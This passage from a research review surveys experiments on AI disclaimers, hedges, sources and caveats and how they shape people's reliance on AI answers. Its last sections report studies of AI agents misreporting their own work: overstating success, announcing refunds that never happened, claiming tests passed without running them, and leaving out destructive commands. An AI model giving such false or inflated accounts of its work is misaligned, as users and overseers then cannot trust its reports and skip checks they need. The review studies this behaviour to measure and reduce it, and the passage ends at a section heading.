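The request to verify brought no such improvement on the jars, where the advice ranged from far too low to far too high. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio under three rules for how far a person had to move towards the advice to count as relying on it, and the request did not raise the ratio significantly under any of them. When relying meant moving more than halfway, for example, the ratio was 1.38 with the request and 1.32 without. People who saw the request did move less towards the advice on average, so it seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at telling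 good estimates from bad ones.

In both tasks, Bo and colleagues measured reliance but not verification. They had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who read "Remember to verify" could only think again. The reminder did not lead people to spend much longer on the advice either.

Blanchard and colleagues describe this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The LSAT results suggest the opposite, because the request changed how often people followed bad advice but did not significantly lower their ratings of its accuracy.

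### Disclaimers in a tutor's replies

A few months before that experiment, some of the same researchers tried a similar request in a real course. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian university's database course a tutor built on GPT-4 in spring 2024. Of the 219 students enrolled, 199 completed the assignment for bonus credit. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

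For some randomly chosen students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer about its limitations and a request to be careful about accuracy. The model generated the wording, which varied a little, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." These were still blanket disclaimers because the tutor added one to every reply.

The question was too hard for the tutor, and its explanations were often poor. After students consulted it, their marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw disclaimers and by 0.14 among those who didn't (p = .06). Students who saw disclaimers also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but this difference could easily have been chance (p = .19).

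The researchers conclude that the disclaimers improved students' performance, but these figures don't support so firm a claim. The classroom study also has the opposite problem to the trial with ambiguous cases, because the tutor did more harm than good on this question. Anything that made students rely on it less would have raised their marks, and a student who ignored it completely would have lost nothing. To test whether the disclaimers made reliance more appropriate, the researchers would have needed a second question that the tutor usually got right.

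Students who saw disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = .03). They may have been adding detail or challenging its answers. In one conversation that the researchers reproduce, a student questions the tutor's first answer, but asking the same chatbot again doesn't verify what it said. Some students said they wanted easier ways to check answers, such as textbook citations or links to the course material.

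### Judging true and false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found a clearer benefit from a fixed warning. They showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six of the answers were correct, six contained subtle inventions and six contained obvious ones. For the colour of the sun as seen from space, for example, the correct answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet, and the obvious one was neon green, supposedly a secret kept by space agencies. Half of the participants saw, with every answer, a line based on ChatGPT's disclaimer at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

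The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of subtly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, and of obviously false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Correct answers scored about 4.0 with or without it. People recognised 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate with the warning, compared with 25% without it.

The same notice was attached to all 18 answers, so it contained no information about which were false. It helped participants distinguish among the answers because they supplied that information themselves. Many people know enough to doubt a neon-green sun, and a warning can prompt them to use that knowledge, but the developer with 100 scripts had no such knowledge.

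The greater scepticism only partly showed in participants' behaviour. They clicked "dislike" more often on false answers when they saw the warning, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share". Nahar and colleagues caution that people who take online surveys may be better than the general public at spotting falsehoods. The survey also asked for an accuracy rating after every answer, a strong prompt to think about accuracy that someone using ChatGPT to plan a meal would not get.

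### Two null results

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about where a chatbot's information comes from. They asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation about it with a fictional chatbot, ChatAI. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

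The disclaimer did not significantly reduce trust in the chatbot, ChatAI (p = .114), or the credibility of its information (p = .152). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was below the minimum size the researchers had decided in advance to count. By the researchers' measure, the association between people's existing attitudes to chatbots and their trust was about eight times as strong as the disclaimer's effect.

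Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources. Inattention can't fully explain the null result, though, because the disclaimer had no significant effect among those who passed either. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too generic, or that the information agreed with what people already believed.

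The information was also correct, so if the disclaimer had made people distrust it, their judgment would have got worse. Similarly, the warning tested by Nahar and colleagues did not change ratings of correct answers.

The experiments by Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, are a harder test of disclaimers because the information was misleading. In the first, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everybody. The rest read an unrelated article about a radio host. For one group, the misleading article ended with ChatGPT's own disclaimer, the same two sentences that the medical students saw. After a short word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with statements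 about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated content.

People who read the misleading article agreed more with its ideas than those who read about the radio host, and the disclaimer did not significantly change this (p = .638). It also did not significantly reduce their trust in AI (p = .109), although the evidence that it had no effect on trust was weak. Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. This lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. The banners about a sycophantic chatbot had a similar result, so scepticism about a source evidently doesn't always reduce reliance on what it produces.

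Spearing and colleagues suggest that sceptical readers may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. In a second experiment, with 620 people, they followed the article with a correction, which stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence (p = .008), and when it was combined with a general passage about AI's faults, the article had no detectable influence. The difference between the correction alone and the passage alone was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the correction worked better. A correction is also stronger than a targeted statement that nobody has checked the output, because the reader learns that somebody checked and found errors.

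### The claim that disclaimers backfire

Some critics go further and argue that disclaimers increase trust, because users take them as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, calls this a "transparency paradox" and also claims to have found evidence of *banner blindness*, the habit of ignoring whatever appears where websites usually put notices. In his survey, 52 people read short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in small type, at the end in bold, or in a banner at the top. After each passage, respondents rated how much they trusted it, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

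The placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on its reported influence. The claim about banner blindness is based on two averages on a five-point scale, 3.11 for AI passages with a top banner and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. That difference is negligible, since individual ratings typically varied by more than a point. The two averages may also cover different sets of subjects, because Todkar gives the same 3.12 average for passages without disclaimers in all three subjects combined.

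Those respondents rated the influence of a disclaimer they had not seen, yet they gave it an average of 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 that others gave to disclaimers that were present. People apparently chose a number near the middle of the scale whether or not they had seen a disclaimer, so the question can't have measured influence well.

The evidence for the transparency paradox is weaker still. Todkar bases it on written comments, such as one respondent's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. He reports that trust in the AI passages was fairly high, but he gives no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which the claim needs. The disclaimer on those passages, "This is general information about AI systems and may be inaccurate or incomplete", was also ambiguous, because a reader could think it described the passage's subject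 rather than who or what wrote it. The survey doesn't show that users trust a chatbot more for admitting its faults, though some may well do so.

### What could reconcile the results

Apart from Todkar's survey, the experiments differ in several ways at once, and any of these could explain why some disclaimers had an effect and others didn't.

| Task | Where the disclaimer appeared | Could people catch an error by thinking? | Result |
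|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous medical cases | In a prominent notice | No, since both diagnoses fitted | No effect found |
| LSAT questions | At the end of the advice | Yes, by rereading the argument | More appropriate reliance |
| Jars of beans | At the end of the advice | Hardly, since many beans were hidden | More caution, but no better judgment |
| Database assignment | At the end of each reply | Yes, with knowledge of the course | Smaller loss of marks, not significant |
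| True and false answers | With each answer | Often, from general knowledge | Lower ratings for false answers only |
| Sunscreen advice | Before the conversation | No, since the information was correct | No significant effect on trust |
| Economics article | After the article | Seldom, without knowing some economics | No effect found |

Novelty could explain some of these differences, but not all of them. The medical students and the readers of the economics article saw ChatGPT's standard wording, which many of them had probably met before. The request in the LSAT experiment was less familiar, and people saw it only four times. People quickly habituate to repeated warnings, so its effect might not have lasted, as Bo and colleagues caution. However, Nahar and colleagues also adapted ChatGPT's wording and found an effect, while the disclaimer about ChatAI's data sources was new to its readers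 and had almost no effect.

Placement explains the results somewhat better. In the LSAT experiment and the database course, the disclaimer was part of the reply, so anyone who read to the end saw it. Readers of the sunscreen conversation saw the disclaimer before the conversation began, and most couldn't recall it correctly afterwards. Placement may therefore determine whether people notice a disclaimer. It is less likely to explain the results for the medical students, who had a prominent notice in front of them.

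Asking for an action may explain the LSAT result, since "Remember to verify this information" gives the reader something to do. But "Check important info" is also a request, and it failed twice, perhaps because it is easier to ignore when the reader first has to decide what is important. The warning used by Nahar and colleagues had an effect without requesting any action.

How much a disclaimer can reduce reliance on AI depends on how much people trusted it beforehand. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the advice alone followed it 56% of the time when it was no help to them, whereas the medical students followed ChatGPT's advice only about 15% of the time. Self-reported trust is a less reliable guide. The database students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7 before they began, yet the tutor's poor explanations made them more confident.

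The explanation that best fits these results is that a general disclaimer helps when people can find the error by thinking about what is in front of them. It accounts for the difference between the LSAT questions and the jars, where the same people saw the same disclaimer, and it matches Spearing and colleagues' account of why scepticism wasn't enough. But it explains only a handful of experiments, after the fact, and the LSAT result could still be chance. A proper test would keep the disclaimer the same and vary only how easily people could find the errors.

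If the explanation is right, the LSAT result is a poor guide to the migration script. A careful reader can find a flaw in a short argument by rereading it, but the developer can't learn from rereading the script that a few hundred real addresses have no postcode. A request to verify would help her only if it led her to run the script on a copy of the data. None of these experiments recorded whether a disclaimer led anyone to do that kind of check.

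## Experiments on caveats attached to particular answers

Most experiments on caveats about a single answer test statements of confidence, such as "I'm not sure". Few test statements that a check was not made. The developer would learn to be careful with the migration script if she were told "I'm not sure this works". If she were told "I have not run it on a copy of the real data", she would also learn which test to run, so she might respond differently. The closest evidence on statements about missing checks comes from a system that sometimes reported that it had no data, and from labels on unreviewed research.

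With either kind of caveat, it matters which answers people stop following. If a caveat makes people reject right answers as often as wrong ones, they become more cautious but no better at choosing which answers to rely on.

### When the system has no data

Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, tested a chatbot that plays *personas*, fictional characters that each represent a group of real people. They based two personas, Linda and Mark, on a survey of about 10,000 Americans' attitudes to AI. They asked 54 users to find out seven things about a persona, including how it felt about using generative AI to write for social media. The survey had no data on that, so the correct response was "No answer". The other options were that the persona was in favour, was opposed, was not sure or refused to say.

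In 39 cases the chatbot mentioned that it had no data on the topic, and 6 of those users (15%) still answered incorrectly. In the other 15 cases it didn't mention this, and 11 users (73%) answered incorrectly.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the notice, because the chatbot also made up fewer answers when it said it had no data. A fairer comparison uses only the 28 users who got a made-up answer. Half of those answers still included the notice. One first said that the survey gave no clear indication of the group's opinion, then quoted percentages on a related subject. From Kaate and colleagues' counts, 5 of the 14 users who saw a made-up answer with the notice were wrong, compared with 11 of the 14 who saw one without it. If the notice made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time.

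Kaate and colleagues did not assign the notice at random. The chatbot produced it for only some users, and the made-up answers that came with it may have been less convincing in other ways. The notice also gave the solution away, since a user who read that there was no data only had to choose "No answer". By contrast, a developer who is told that her script was not run still has to work out whether it is faulty. The experiment also can't show whether such notices make people reject right answers, because the only right answer the chatbot could give was that it didn't know.

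Even so, it is some evidence that people use a plain statement that support is missing when it appears next to a confident-sounding answer. The surrounding text made this harder. One user complained that the chatbot had only a sentence and a half of information and that "The rest was not needed."

### "Not peer reviewed"

Scientists often post a paper online as a *preprint* before peer review, in which other experts in the field examine it. A journalist who calls a source a preprint is therefore telling readers that this particular paper has not been peer reviewed, much as the statement about the migration script disclosed a missing check.

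In *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle report five studies of how non-scientists in Germany and the United States respond to the label "preprint". In the first two, people found results from preprints as credible as results from peer-reviewed articles. In the next two, people who had read an explanation of peer review found the preprints less credible. In the fifth, a shorter explanation had the same effect. *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*, which describes a checklist for judging preprints, cites this result but calls it uncertain whether lay people really understand the concepts.

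When asked what the word "preprint" meant to them, some people in *Public understanding of preprints* thought it meant that the research had already passed peer review, the opposite of its actual meaning. One reader trusted such research more because it had "gone through multiple sets of eyes". Others thought the word meant that the information was confirmed, or simply ready to be printed.

A statement that names a missing check can therefore fail to warn readers who don't know what the check is for. A database engineer knows why a migration script needs a trial run, but a shop owner who asked an assistant for one might dismiss "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" as a technicality. Adding "so addresses without a postcode may be lost" would explain why the missing test matters. Wingen and colleagues measured how credible people found the results, so their studies don't establish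 whether an explained label leads people to reject more false findings than true ones, or to look for a second source.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on verbal doubt. In it, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

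One of these groups saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so correct answers were as likely to be hedged as wrong ones.

People agreed with the search engine 81% of the time when none of its answers were hedged, 75% when some were hedged in the first person, and 78% when some were hedged impersonally. Their own answers were correct 64%, 73% and 68% of the time, respectively. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw no hedges. People without access to the search engine were correct 74% of the time, so the hedges at best offset the harm from using a search engine that was wrong half the time.

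Kim and colleagues also looked separately at right and wrong answers, though they hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Hedges lowered agreement with both, but more with wrong answers. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 56% to 48% for wrong answers and from 92% to 89% for right ones. In the impersonal group, it fell from 67% to 52% for wrong answers and from 95% to 83% for right ones.

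The hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so people must have worked that out for themselves. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. Others may have looked harder at the answer or at the titles of its links. This resembles the LSAT experiment, where a fixed request to verify helped people who could find the error by thinking. In this experiment people could also look the answer up, which is closer to the developer's situation.

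Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has a stronger effect, but their evidence is weak. The first-person group differed significantly from the baseline and the impersonal group didn't, which doesn't establish a difference between the two. When the researchers compared the two wordings directly, the only significant difference was that people who saw first-person hedges wanted to use the system less. When they compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell more with the impersonal wording.

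People also had to guess why the search engine was unsure. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 attributed them to a problem with the particular question, such as conflicting sources. Five thought the hedges were meant to encourage checking, and a few thought they were meant to avoid liability. A reader who thinks a hedge is just legal caution has little reason to act on it. A statement such as "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" leaves less to guess because it includes the reason for the doubt.

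There was no clear sign that people took the absence of a hedge as proof of a good answer. They agreed with unhedged answers 80% of the time in the first-person group and 85% in the impersonal group, compared with 81% in the group that saw no hedges at all. But half of the answers had hedges, and people might infer more from the absence of a hedge if hedges were rare or if they believed the search engine had good reason to use them.

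### Doubt that matches the system's confidence

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied the effect of wording a model's explanation to match its internal confidence in its answer. They measured the *calibration gap*, which is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence, and the *discrimination gap*, which is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

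People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hedge based on evidence about the answer can therefore help people judge both right and wrong answers, whereas a random hedge leaves them to tell the two apart on their own.

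This depends on the model having a useful internal estimate, whereas a statement about a missing run needs only the log.

### Marking the doubtful part

Some parts of a long answer can be reliable while others are doubtful, so a caveat about a specific part should be more useful than one about the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 Americans, nearly all of them graduates, using eight medical questions like those in the experiment with hedges. The AI's answers were again right half the time. Participants could open the links in each answer or use a search panel beside it, and the software recorded whether they did.

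One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty score for each. A fourth saw the answers with each word shaded red, in a darker shade the lower the probability the model had assigned to that word.

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and two had undesirable effects. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw only the answers. People who saw the diagram didn't agree more often, but they checked less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%.

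Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram replaced outside checking, because people felt able to judge the answer from the arguments in front of them. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw shaded words. The researchers think the shading reassured people, because readers who see a few words in red may take the others to be reliable.

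No display lowered agreement with wrong answers while leaving agreement with right ones unchanged. If anything, the bar seems to have made people agree less with right answers (about 77%, compared with 82% or 83%) and more with wrong ones (55% or 56%, compared with 47% to 52%), though the difference in pattern between the groups was not significant. The percentages in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but both show lower agreement with right answers and higher agreement with wrong ones among people who saw the bar.

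The experiment is a poor test of whether pointing to part of an answer helps, because the three displays used different pictures and different ways of estimating uncertainty, as well as dividing the answer more or less finely. The researchers also deliberately left the estimates uncorrected, although models are often overconfident when they are wrong. A marker can't direct people to an error if the model assigns high confidence to the mistaken words.

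Other results suggest that it matters a great deal which parts of an answer are marked. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions with some parts highlighted. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers worked faster and made better-aimed edits when the highlights showed the parts that a separate model predicted they were most likely to need to edit. The first result agrees with that of Bo and colleagues, who found that marking improbable words in LSAT advice made people follow less of both the good advice and the bad.

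Highlighting worked better still on single facts. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to research and compare products with a search tool built on a language model. People relied on the tool too much when it got a fact wrong. In a second experiment, some people saw colour highlighting on information that might be incorrect. They spotted the errors much more often and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. A product fact is short and easy to look up, so people who see it highlighted know what to check and how. A statement that particular code was not run also tells readers what to check and how, though running the code may take longer than a search.

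### Known weaknesses, sources and contradictions

Some information can help people judge an answer without expressing doubt about it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Ángel Cabrera and colleagues told people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of case, such as a type of image it tended to get wrong. Their 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds with the system's help. The descriptions could improve participants' accuracy by helping them notice the system's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was strong.

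A description of this kind is broader than a targeted statement because it covers every case of a type. "This assistant's migration scripts often fail on incomplete addresses" would be true whether or not the assistant had tested the script in question, but it gives the developer a particular fault to look for.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of sources. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources.

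When there was no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Few interventions in this field move both figures in the right direction. Explanations without sources raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. (People were more willing to accept wrong answers than right ones at the outset because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

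| What people saw | Agreement with wrong answers | Agreement with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but", compared with no hedge | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| "It's not clear, but", compared with no hedge | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Sources, compared with the bare answer | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| An explanation, compared with the bare answer | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Both, compared with the bare answer | 78% → 77% | 67% → 80% |

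The sources helped partly because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, as the researchers had found. Users of an actual assistant can't count on that. Even with sources, participants accepted nearly three quarters of the AI's wrong answers, whether or not the answers included an explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect how careful they already were.

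Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. The researchers had not planned the contradictions or assigned them at random, so people may have been harder to fool on those three questions for other reasons. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether a harmless slip would make people reject a right answer too.

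The developer should expect a smaller and less certain effect from learning that nobody ran the script than from reading an error message, because the error message contradicts the answer, while the missing check is only a lack of evidence for it.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares a blanket disclaimer, a targeted statement about a missing check, and no notice among the same people over weeks of using an assistant. The experiments on hedges, uncertainty displays and sources each gave people eight questions in one sitting, too few to show whether they would stop paying attention.

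Researchers could build the comparison around the 100 scripts. They would recruit developers, give each of them the same 100 scripts over four weeks, and let the assistant's log determine which 30 had not been run on realistic data. As in the earlier example, 20% of the untested scripts and 2% of the tested ones would be faulty, and a developer could find the faults only by running the script on a copy of the data. The researchers would not reveal that they were interested in warnings, and would assign each developer at random to one of four groups:

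- No notice appears under any script.
- "AI can make mistakes, please check" appears under all 100.
- "AI can make mistakes, please check" appears only under the 30 untested scripts.
- "I have not run this on realistic data" appears only under the 30 untested scripts.

A targeted statement differs from a footer in both timing and wording, so without the third group, nobody could tell which was responsible if the fourth group did better than the second. Comparing the third group with the second would isolate the effect of timing, and comparing it with the fourth would isolate the effect of wording. All the notices should appear in the same place and in the same type, so that visibility doesn't explain the result.

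The main measure, taken from the command log, would be whether the developer ran an untested script on the copied data before using it. The researchers would also record how many faulty scripts she used, how many sound ones she discarded, and how long she spent on scripts that the assistant had already tested. The last two measures are needed because a notice that merely made people distrust everything would otherwise look successful.

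The number of developers depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that people run the missing check on 30% of untested scripts under a blanket disclaimer, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 159

independent decisions. The fourth week matters most for habituation, and each developer would see only about 7.5 untested scripts in it. Her decisions would also resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.2, the value that Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their own experiment, then 7.5 decisions by one person are worth only

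7.5 / (1 + 6.5 × 0.2) ≈ 3.3

independent ones. Each group would then need about 49 developers, or nearly 200 in all, and more if the researchers corrected for making several comparisons.

A company that sells a coding assistant could afford that, but it would be a large undertaking for a university. Each developer would see only six faulty untested scripts a month, so the researchers could save money by making more of the scripts faulty. But developers would then find a fault nearly every time they followed up a notice, and would have less reason to start ignoring the notices than in ordinary work.

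Comparing the first week with the fourth would be the most informative, since the difference between the warnings in the app store experiment appeared only over time. If the developers who saw the targeted statement ran far more checks than the others in the first week but no more in the fourth, its advantage would have worn off, and a company would need another way to get the check done.

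## How accurately AI systems report what they checked

In the experiment proposed above, scripts carry a notice based on the assistant's log. In ordinary use, the notice depends on the model's own account of its work. The developer learns that nobody ran the migration on real data only if the model keeps track of what it ran and reports it correctly. If it reports a test that never happened, she may skip a check she would otherwise have made. Several research groups have compared agents' claims with what the agents did. The overall rates of false reports they found range from almost zero to three quarters, largely because they counted different things.

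### Claims that go beyond the records

Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that included any, and kept 435 that described the agent's own work. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the judgments. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they showed. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

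The figure measures only overclaiming, because skipping a test did not by itself make a report unfaithful. "All unit tests pass" would count as faithful if they did pass, even if the report never mentioned that the migration had not run on real data. A study that also counted misleading omissions could find a higher rate.

To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, the researchers started with 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had classed as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. To get clear examples, they kept only the passages in which a user objected and the agent admitted the error. They could establish what had gone wrong for 339 claims.

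| What the agent did | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", though some controls on the page were unchanged |
| Misreported an observation | 45 (13.3%) | A rise from 6 to 14 pending tasks, when there were 10 |
| Gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | One audio function as the definite cause of a silence, though no test had isolated it |
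| Credited evidence to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on that PR", which had closed an hour before the fix existed |

(Some claims belong to more than one category.)

Only 21 of the 339 claims misreported the result of a check. Usually the agent had done real work but claimed too much for it. In 110 claims, part of the required work was missing or a problem remained. In 71, the code failed under a condition it was supposed to handle. In 56, the agent treated an edit or a narrow check as proof that the whole feature worked. These proportions may not hold for errors that nobody noticed, because the sample includes only claims that a user objected to.

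Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The times exclude the gaps before each user message, so they leave out most of the user's own thinking and checking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, though some may have been annoyed by the broken software rather than the AI's report.

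The sample of 435 reports also has limits. The developers worked on public projects and had agreed to session logging, so they were probably early adopters. Sessions may not have been logged if the developers abandoned the output. According to Tang and colleagues, the sessions date from January to April 2026, before the release of the strongest current models. Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as describing only the reports they sampled, not all of SWE-chat.

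### Two reports with real checks behind them

The agent that reported "All clean" after running Biome, an error-finding tool, had also successfully built the project and checked its translations. But its Biome command kept only the output lines containing "Checked", so the agent would not have seen any line describing an error. Biome can print the summary line that remained even when it has found problems.

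Telling this agent to mention every check it had skipped would not have helped, because it had run the tool but misread the output. Yang and colleagues suggest showing the retained line next to the claim, so that a developer can see how little the line establishes.

The agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" was supposed to update a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into a project. The pull request drew its changes from a contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main project.

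The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded the changes again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request did not change. It eventually worked out that it had been sending the changes to the main project instead of the contributor's copy. It then uploaded them to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request contained them and could be merged. The 225 tests provided evidence about whether the code worked, but not about where it had been uploaded.

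### Why other studies find different rates

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found much less false reporting. Parikh gave coding agents a small project and a one-line instruction. Each project had a proper solution, a shortcut that only looked finished, and a hidden check. He tested 14 combinations of model and software on six scenarios, three times each. For each combination, 12 of the runs involved a job to finish. In those runs, most combinations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

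In a separate count, Parikh compared each agent's final message with its command log. He looked for runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, never mentioned a destructive command, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. The count includes both false claims and omissions, so it can't be compared directly with the 37.24%.

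Twelve runs are also too few to rule out a substantial problem. An agent that misreported a shortcut 20% of the time would still get through all 12 runs without doing so in

0.8¹² ≈ 0.07,

or 7%, of such trials. And the measure is narrow. An agent that worked properly but overstated what its tests proved, like the one with the pull request, took no shortcut and so wouldn't count.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether work that agents submitted as finished was correct. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, based on the histories of real projects, and ran hidden tests after each request. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of whole series. Small error rates add up over a series, since an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time gets 20 in a row right only

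0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

of the time. In the experiment, agents got through 39% of the series without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. (The 51% includes series in which they later repaired the damage.) A request that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that didn't.

An agent can fail this test without misreporting anything it did. If it writes its own tests, runs them and truthfully reports that they pass, it may still fail the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues would object only if the agent claimed more than its own tests showed.

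Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task it failed. In one example, a customer-service agent announces a refund that does not appear in the database. Advani analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of those, or 36%. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

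Those 616 false claims occurred in only 6% of all the conversations. The rate can depend heavily on the denominator. An agent that fails one task in a hundred and hides that failure has a false-success rate of 100% among failures and 1% among all tasks. A user who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs to know the share of such announcements that are false. If all 8,146 successful conversations ended with an announcement of success, that share is 616 / 8,762, or about 7%.

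On a different set of tasks, with older models such as GPT-4o, Advani found that agents falsely reported success in 76% of failed runs. That figure covers only agents that sometimes admitted failure, and it excludes runs that stopped without reporting any status.

Tang and colleagues examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer had objected to something and found inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of them. The figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

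| What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 coding reports | 37% |
| Objections to an inaccurate self-report | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 23% |
| False claims of success | 1,730 failed customer-service conversations | 36% |
| False claims of success | All 9,876 customer-service conversations | 6% |
| False claims of success | 1,879 failed runs by older agents that reported a status | 76% |
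| Submitted work that failed hidden tests | Programming requests taken one at a time | About 5% |
| Shortcuts reported as finished jobs | 12 runs for each combination of model and software | None for most |

Even within one sample, the error rate depends on whether it is counted by claim or by report. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for a detector, covering 2,356 claims from 409 of their reports, imply that about 480 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The share of reports with a problem was higher, at more than one in three, because a long report has more chances to contain an error. None of these studies measured how often assistants cite sources they have not opened, so the rates may not apply to a legal memo.

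### How much agents leave out

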